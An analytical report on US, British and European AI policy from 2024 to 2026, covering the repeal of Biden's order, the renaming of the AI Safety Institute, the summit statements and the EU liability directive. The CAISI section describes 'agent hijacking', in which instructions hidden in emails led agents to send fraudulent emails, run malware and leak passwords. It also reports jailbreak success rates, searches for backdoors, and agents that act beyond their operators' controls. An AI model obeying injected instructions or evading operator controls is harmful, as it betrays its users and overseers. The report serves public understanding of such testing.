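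### How much concern about China explains

Trump and his allies worried about competition in AI long before R1. Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019, during his first term. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Logan Paul that the United States had to take the lead and spend as much energy as it took to compete with China, according to NBC News' *Trump appears on YouTuber Logan Paul's podcast*. He did not dismiss the dangers of AI, and TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* described his feelings about the technology as mixed.

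Others had linked this concern to Biden's order well before the repeal. In March 2024 Senator Ted Cruz and the former senator Phil Gramm warned that Biden's "aggressive regulation" could "deny America global leadership in AI", in an article that Davis Polk quotes. That summer the Washington Examiner reported that critics saw the order as a risk to American dominance over rivals like China. The day after the repeal, The Washington Times reported that Trump supporters who feared China's rise welcomed the decision because they thought it would keep the country competitive. Sacks was therefore making an existing argument on 27 January, with a new and vivid example.

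The worry about China came before the repeal, so the rivalry explanation passes its hoop test, but passing adds little support. In the podcast, Trump connected China with the supply of electricity, not with safety rules, and he is not known to have linked China to safety rules anywhere else before the repeal. His stated aim of "global dominance" is also ambiguous, because a president who wanted looser rules for commercial or ideological reasons would have found it an attractive way to describe them.

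The timing of Trump's first pledge to revoke the order suggests that competition with China did not drive the decision. He made the pledge within five weeks of Biden's order, in a speech about censorship, and never gave any sign of reconsidering. If competition had been the reason, he or his advisers would probably have considered how much the order burdened American developers. In December 2023 it had placed almost no burden on them, because the reporting requirement was new and covered only models larger than any then on sale.

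The way Trump repealed the order also fits partisan reversal better than concern about China. Officials trying to remove only what weakened the country against China would probably have kept some provisions, perhaps including the plan to make cloud companies report certain foreign customers. Trump revoked the whole order. Losing the reporting plan may have mattered little, since the emergency powers behind such rules survived, but it suggests that officials were cancelling a list of Biden's orders rather than choosing between provisions.

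Industry pressure is harder to judge. Vance had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation of AI (Fortune, 2024), and Sacks was a venture capitalist. These connections may well explain why the complaints included "innovation" as well as "censorship". But the investors' move towards Trump was news in July 2024, seven months after Trump promised to revoke the order, so they more likely strengthened his commitment than prompted it. Some supporters instead objected on legal grounds. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity praised Trump for respecting "the proper limits of presidential emergency powers", apparently a reference to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to demand reports. This was one of the few objections aimed directly at the safety provisions, and it did not depend on competition with China.

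Trump would almost certainly have revoked the order without any concern about China, with a probability of about 90%, perhaps higher. Hostility to Biden's policies, and to what Republicans saw as censorship and left-wing bias in AI, explains his promise to revoke it, the timing of that promise and the sweeping form of the repeal. Rivalry with China probably had more influence on the policy that replaced the order, because officials made winning a race its whole purpose. Campaign papers from late 2023 could change this judgement if they showed that advisers urged Trump to cancel the order because the order would help China.

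## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

President Trump ended Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, but he kept the government body that tests frontier models. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay inside NIST, and developers would still decide whether to let it test their models.

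Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, called the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both could be right, because a testing body can keep its duties but lose money, staff or the freedom to publish its findings.

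### Lutnick's statement and the new mandate

Lutnick's own statement was hostile. "For far too long," he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was a strange way to describe AISI, which had no power to regulate anyone. The charge of censorship echoes Trump's complaint about the 2023 order. Lutnick still said that AI systems would have to meet national security standards.

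After this quotation, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks in a much calmer tone. Some closely follow Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, in which he told the institute to lead unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act harmfully without direction. Under Lutnick, CAISI would still be the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

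| | AISI, until June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Unclassified tests of frontier models before and after release | Unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security |
| Agreements | Voluntary, with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators |
| Named risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
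| Guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Foreign AI systems | Not among its main tasks | Abilities, adoption and hidden flaws of adversaries' systems |
| Work abroad | Joint tests and a network of similar institutes | Resisting "burdensome" foreign rules and seeking US dominance of standards |

Autonomy is missing from the list. Officials may have cut it on purpose, since the word "demonstrable" seems chosen to exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed. But "such as" left the center free to study it anyway, and by October 2026, sixteen months after Lutnick's statement, the center was working on loss of control again. It co-wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which offers developers ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's controls.

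Lutnick's additions concern other countries. CAISI would compare American and "adversary" AI systems, track how widely people adopt foreign ones, and search adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) and other covert behaviour. It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The work on foreign AI systems is plainly about China. Opposing foreign regulation is more about the European Union, which had the strictest AI law affecting American companies, and rivalry with China explains it only indirectly.

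In practice, CAISI kept working with allies. AISI had helped launch an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network, under a new name that also omits "safety", later published key practices for measuring AI systems, according to NIST's list of the center's output.

Officials seem to have settled most of the center's duties before they settled its name. Shortly before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited a source who said an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities. This is only one person's account of one draft, but it counts against the idea that officials removed "safety" from the title because they had decided to stop the safety work, since the draft name still included the word. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*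 similarly described the center's primary role in the final version as "more or less the same".

Axios reported that the institute had narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, and that both parties considered it important. Concern about China probably helped it survive, because Republicans could more easily defend a center that exposed the flaws of Chinese models than one they associated with Biden. If so, the same rivalry that is used to argue against safety commitments gave officials a reason to keep testing.

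### What the center found about Chinese models

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish the results. NIST published the first results on 30 September in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

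The security results were more striking. In "agent hijacking", an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

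The center's later work suggests that it was not producing advertisements for American companies, although Lutnick's comments invite that suspicion. He announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In September 2025 the center found that one American model cost 35% less to run than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But in May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reported that the new DeepSeek model was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

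The V4 Pro evaluation also shows how the center measures China's distance from the frontier. It borrows a method from school examinations, called item response theory, in which statisticians estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the models are the students:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty of task − ability of model))

CAISI scores models' abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving any given task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

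CAISI converts the gap in scores into a gap in months by finding the American model that performed most like the Chinese one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, and because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results. But the estimate is an average over particular tasks, and another reasonable set of tasks could easily change it by some months.

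The gap then narrowed by that measure. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the center judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, to be about as capable as an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months. The lag in hacking was four months. GLM-5.2 also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that the center tried, although American models with private weights held out longer against attacks tailored to them. GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were weaker. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten practical tasks that involved building an attack on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

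A week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI and the British institute published a joint test of it, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no human defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so attacking it was easier than breaking into a well-run company. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

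### Money, staff and access

Congress gives the center $10 million a year. It set aside up to the same amount for AISI in 2024, so the renaming brought no obvious cut. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total for 2026 at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years. One bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million, and the draft of another would authorise $100 million.

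The center's technical staff remained strong. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom Biden's officials had hired, still led its safety work.

The institute's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but dropped him within days. According to the department, officials picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns on his fourth day, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Fall resigned after three months, Axios reported on 20 July (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), and the director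 of NIST took over temporarily.

Access to American models is harder to follow because the agreements are mostly out of public view. CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that had agreed to testing, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of those three agreements from its website without explanation. The removal did not in itself cancel the agreements, and the GLM-5.2 assessment, dated two months later, suggests that co-operation continued. For its comparisons, the center used versions of Anthropic and OpenAI models with some safeguards switched off, which the companies do not offer to the public.

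The center also signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. It agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before agencies purchase it.

### Who decides what the center may publish

In June 2026 the administration ordered CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Trump had just signed an order giving other agencies the lead in classified tests of models' hacking ability. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to let the center publish again where possible. Budd (2026) argued that the center's work helped American developers and had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. He was using competition with China to argue for more openness about testing, although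 the administration used it to justify loosening rules.

The halt was partial or short. NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after the date on its cover, and the Kimi K3 results within a week of that. An assessment of GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model, came later. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too sweeping, because by then the center had published these three assessments and its guidance on incidents.

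The complaint has more force when applied to the lack of assessments of American models. AISI had published a test of one, carried out with the British institute before the model's release. Since the halt, all the center's published assessments of individual models have been of Chinese ones, with American models used for comparison. Readers can learn from them that Kimi K3 will help with a cyberattack, but they learn far less about the dangers of the more capable American models, which most people in the United States use.

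Findings on Chinese censorship have also disappeared from the center's evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, reported that the model endorsed about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The 2026 assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have no such section. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick in August to explain the omission, noting that the Action Plan had specifically called for this research. The V4 Pro assessment came out a month before the halt, so the halt cannot be the whole explanation. The omission suggests that exposing China's weaknesses was not the administration's only concern.

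The center was renamed a second time that autumn, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This time the change had little to do with the center itself. Federal agencies were replacing "artificial intelligence" with the president's preferred term, "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026. The center continued testing models under its third name.

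A less visible change, in who oversees the center, matters more. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed poor co-ordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press quoted two former officials as saying that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

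Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters answer that a center close to the president could gain influence and perhaps money. Supporters have a case, because the center has lacked influence. It had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department blocked access to them in 2026, but Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision. The center was also never legally independent, because it has always belonged to a department whose head the president can dismiss.

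But an informal arrangement is a poor way to gain influence, because it leaves no public record of who asked for a change to a report and gives a tester who disagrees no formal procedure to rely on. Nobody has shown that officials altered a result, but they have decided who runs the center and when it may publish. That is enough to make the center's silence about American models hard to interpret.

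### Britain changed the name first

Britain had dropped the word "safety" nearly four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed its 2023 mandate. Kyle linked the change to economic growth but said the institute's work would stay the same. He did not present the change as a response to competition with China.

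He has so far been right about testing. The American center has $10 million, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, implying a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer, which also counts the American loan, puts the British budget at almost six times the American one and the British staff at more than three times. Britain spends this money although the leading developers are mostly American. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the accompanying documents credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This is an imperfect measure of who found more, because companies may have left out American findings they received privately, but the difference is large.

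Like the American center, the British institute has no direct power over developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so access to political leaders need not weaken a testing body. The American center's troubles came from a small budget, the loss of two directors in three months, and officials who could stop its reports without giving a public reason.

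## Why did the 2025 Paris summit turn from safety to competitiveness?

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It followed the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement, and three days later Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The refusals made headlines but did little harm to AI safety, because the drafters had already left out almost everything about severe dangers from the text that about sixty signatories accepted.

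### What the drafters left out

At Seoul, ministers warned about weapons and about AI evading oversight, and they hoped to propose risk thresholds at the summit in France. The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, sets no thresholds and does not mention weapons or loss of control. The signatories praised the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", roughly the risks from false or manipulated content.

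CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* concludes that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which is nearly right. The word "safe" appears in two lists of desirable qualities, each time between "ethical" and "secure", but neither list gives a basis for testing a model or deciding not to release one.

Most of the statement is about sharing AI's benefits. Governments wanted to give poorer countries better access to it and stop a few companies from dominating the market. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and, for the first time at one of these summits, discussed its energy use. They reaffirmed plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance under the United Nations.

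Someone who worries more about unemployment or monopoly than about bioweapons could reasonably call this an improvement, but the statement could have added the new subjects without dropping the old ones. It covered linguistic diversity and an ethics forum in Thailand, so there was easily room for a paragraph continuing the work on thresholds.

There was also still evidence of severe risks. A week before the summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred contributors had published the first International AI Safety Report. Loss of control over AI was a frequent topic at the side events. Many of the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so. But according to CSIS, none of them presented a framework at the summit, and they used the event to show new products.

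Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, found the draft so vague that it urged countries not to sign. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. The *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, sets out the organisers' case for their approach. It describes a search for consensus across the whole field, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, with safety frameworks as one item among several. This explains why safety was only one part of the agenda, but not why the final statement contained so little about it.

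### France had widened the agenda before Trump took office

The two officials were reporting on a working group that prepared the summit's discussion of governance. It brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. It met for seven months, so it must have started by about July 2024, while Joe Biden was president and half a year before DeepSeek released its R1 model. Neither Trump's return nor the alarm over R1 can have prompted the broader approach.

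The final wording came later, but still before Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February, which many people remember as the turning point. The EU's member states had all voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). American diplomats had 17 days between the inauguration and that vote to press for changes. If they did, they had little success, because the passages on inclusion and international governance that Washington reportedly disliked stayed in.

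President Emmanuel Macron wanted a large, optimistic event. The British had limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30 countries, most of which had advanced AI industries. Macron brought more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to Paris. CSIS points out that the larger attendance made agreement much harder but helped France attract investors. It probably also influenced the agenda, since governments of countries without frontier developers have more to say about access to AI than about testing the most advanced models.

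Macron announced that France had secured investment commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. He advertised the country's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for data centres, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for Europe as a whole, of which more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and the Commission added €50 billion. She argued that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

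Competition shaped the French agenda. The Associated Press reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Dayton Daily News, 2025) that the organisers hoped to make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by the contest between the United States and China. But the worry was about falling behind both countries, and the United States was further ahead. If China had had no AI industry, Macron would still have wanted French data centres and a larger share of a market that American companies dominated. There is perhaps an 85% chance that he would have widened the agenda without any concern about China.

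Macron's speech showed the same priorities. When he described a European model of AI, he spoke of protecting intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, on which the European Commission had based its approach since 2020.

### What Vance argued

On his first foreign trip as vice president, Vance said near the start of his speech that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), records the four main points he then made: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs.

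He defended putting opportunity first by saying that officials at such conferences are too averse to risk. Restricting AI now, he argued, would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly help established companies. The concern about established companies is serious when rules apply to everybody, because a large firm can spread its legal costs over more customers. It is a weak objection to the 2023 order's reporting duty, which would have applied mainly to the established companies themselves.

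Vance took his examples of regulation from European laws that have little to do with frontier AI. He criticised the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, for making American companies police "so-called misinformation". He also complained that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, left small firms with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users to avoid them. He warned that some governments were reportedly thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

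In the passage on ideological bias, Vance repeated the complaint about censorship that Trump had used to begin his campaign against the 2023 order. He also predicted that AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings", but that prediction gives no reason to drop a test for bioweapons.

Vance named no rival in his four points. In the second half of the speech, he accused foreign adversaries of having "weaponized AI software to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", as quoted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, and said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies. He promised to block such efforts and warned other governments against partnering with these regimes. CSIS took this as a hint at China, which is surely right.

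Even there, Vance did not make the race argument in its usual form. He proposed to counter the Chinese threat by protecting American technology and persuading other countries to buy it. He objected to regulation because he thought it would hurt the industry, and Europeans themselves, whatever China did. If he had mainly feared losing to China, he had a good opportunity to tell America's allies that their rules were weakening the whole West. The omission is moderate evidence that China was not his chief reason, though he may have thought that Europeans would care more about their own economies.

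Supporters also thought the speech was mainly about Europe. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precautionary regulation. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) likewise describes the speech as a case for innovation over regulation and international accords. Von der Leyen spoke next, and her theme was also action and optimism, but Vance left without hearing her.

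### Two refusals and China's signature

The American government did not explain why it refused to sign, the Law Gazette noted. CSIS heard that American officials objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections match the complaints in Trump's mass repeal of Biden's orders three weeks earlier. An administration that was removing such language from its own policies was unlikely to endorse it in Paris, whoever else signed.

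Britain refused to sign the summit declaration because, a spokesperson said, it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the government agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Taken at face value, Britain's explanation was that the declaration was too weak on security, which would not be a retreat from safety.

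Not everyone accepted the British government's explanation for refusing to sign the summit statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's credibility. Downing Street also had to deny that it was following Washington. BusinessCloud quoted a spokesperson as saying, "This isn't about the US." LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) gives a slightly different official reason, that the text did not reflect Britain's position on "opportunity" as well as security.

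Britain would have given much the same explanation if it had refused to sign to please Trump and didn't want to admit it. But it kept paying for an unusually large testing institute and later joined a declaration that did deal with severe risks, which both support the official explanation. Nothing in its statements suggests that it refused because of competition with China, unless "national security" was a discreet way of saying so.

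China did sign the summit statement, along with 57 other states, the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the list Canada published. The statement was not binding, so China's signature is weak evidence that it would accept real limits on its developers. At the same summit, China announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, although the body works differently from the American and British institutes. Nobody in Paris was being asked to show restraint, so the summit would not have supported a claim by American officials that only their side was.

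Fear of losing to China is a poor explanation for why most of the signatories accepted a statement without the Seoul agenda. Cambodia, Uruguay and Malta, for example, had no prospect of leading in frontier AI and no lead over China to protect. Their governments may have thought the dangers remote, cared more about access to AI, or simply signed the text the hosts gave them.

### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, now called the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026 and moved further from safety. The summit admitted 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Its main outcome was the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text. Fortune (2026) reports that the declaration was published a day late and that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it by then.

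The declaration's passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, is cautious even for such a document. In it, governments noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important, recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry, and welcomed a voluntary collection of testing tools and benchmarks. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

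This time both the United States and China signed, so Washington probably did not refuse to sign in Paris to avoid endorsing the same statement as Beijing. Brookings suggests that American officials will accept voluntary co-operation as long as nobody creates international rules or a body to enforce them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he welcomed the progression from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic, because too many international forums still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he believed governments had abandoned for decades out of fear. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the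 AI economy. He also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

Kratsios never named China, but he alluded to "competitor nations" whose supposed breakthroughs bore "tell-tale signs of American innovation", apparently accusing them of copying. He also called America the only AI superpower willing and able to help its partners become independent. Most of the speech was a sales pitch, offering new loans, technical volunteers and a programme to combine American chips and models with other countries' own technology. The rivalry here is over customers, which gives Washington a motive to discourage foreign rules that would make American AI harder to sell, whether or not the competitor is Chinese.

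### The Paris Call

Macron returned to safety on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, when he chaired a meeting of about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, most of whom joined by video. He told them that AI was advancing rapidly and posed "real risks to our collective security", according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French presidency published the outcome as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which restored much of what the 2025 statement had left out.

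In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, share warnings about serious incidents, and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

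In 2025 governments promoted open models, whose weights anyone can download, with almost no reservations. In 2026 they still wanted the benefits for research, but acknowledged the danger that users would remove a model's safeguards.

Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The first list of countries had only six names: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The text remained open to new endorsements (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026), and by the next day the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. The British account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention a signature, but it says that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister,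 wanted to stay "clear eyed" about the risks and put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Britain's decision to sign this declaration is consistent with the reason it gave for not signing in 2025, because this one did address harder questions about security. The change of prime minister may also explain the decision.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained with some justification that the declaration was too weak. The companies promised to be able to stop a model but did not agree on a shared limit at which they would have to do so. At Seoul they had at least agreed to set their own limits. The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this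 commitment has little effect in countries without such standards.

| Meeting | Severe risks in the governments' text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, in general terms | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Weapons and evading oversight, with thresholds to follow | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | Refused | Signed |
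| New Delhi, February 2026 | Security, in general terms | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with shared evaluations | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China signed the three texts that planned no specific work on dangerous abilities and did not sign the two that did. Supporters of the race argument can fairly cite this as a sign that Beijing prefers general principles to commitments. But the sample is small, and Western governments led both groups that China did not join.

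Whether the turn away from safety lasted depends on the government. The American position has hardly changed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen ten days after the Paris Call, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. The summit series has not returned to the Seoul agenda either. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

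France did change course on safety, but it remained interested in the competition. On 2 December 2026 Macron's office published a second call, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), this time on competitiveness, and announced a public-private initiative for European AI research. The next day Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he wanted faster investment to keep up with the United States and China. He had wanted the same in February 2025, when the governments he hosted left severe risks out of their statement. His concern about the two countries was much the same both times, so it cannot explain why he gave safety so much more room the second time.

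## Did Europe and Britain loosen their AI rules because of China?

The European Union and Britain both dropped or postponed AI rules between February 2025 and December 2026, but fear of China probably played only a small part. Neither had a lead in frontier AI to lose, and the companies they hoped to catch up with were mostly American. This makes them a useful comparison with the United States.

### The abandoned liability directive

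On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, the European Commission put its AI Liability Directive on a list of bills to withdraw. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant's fault caused the damage, which is difficult when only the defendant knows how the system works. Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) explains that the directive would have let a court order a company to hand over technical documents if the claim was plausible. Once the claimant had proved the other elements of the case, the court could also have presumed causation unless the company disproved it.

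The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Many people suspected American pressure, because Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris the same day. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, wrote that the Commission "added" the directive to the list in its "final" work programme, which suggests a late change. Three weeks earlier, the directive had still seemed to be moving forward. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, published a timetable on 21 January for adopting it by February 2026, and a six-week consultation opened on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025).

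The Commission adopted its decision on the same day as Vance's speech, so the speech can hardly have caused it, although Commission officials already knew what Washington thought of their rules. Frattone accepts that American opposition may have had some influence, but thinks the proposal was in trouble before the summit. Some members of the Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal "unnecessary and premature". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) adds that technology companies had been pushing for simpler rules. None of these accounts mentions competition with China.

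Losing the directive did little harm to frontier safety, since it would not have required anyone to test a model, but it mattered more to people harmed by AI. The EU's revised product liability law covers software, but only for injury, damage to private property and lost data. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a faulty system would still have to rely on national law, without the help the directive would have given in obtaining evidence.

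### Which duties moved and which stayed

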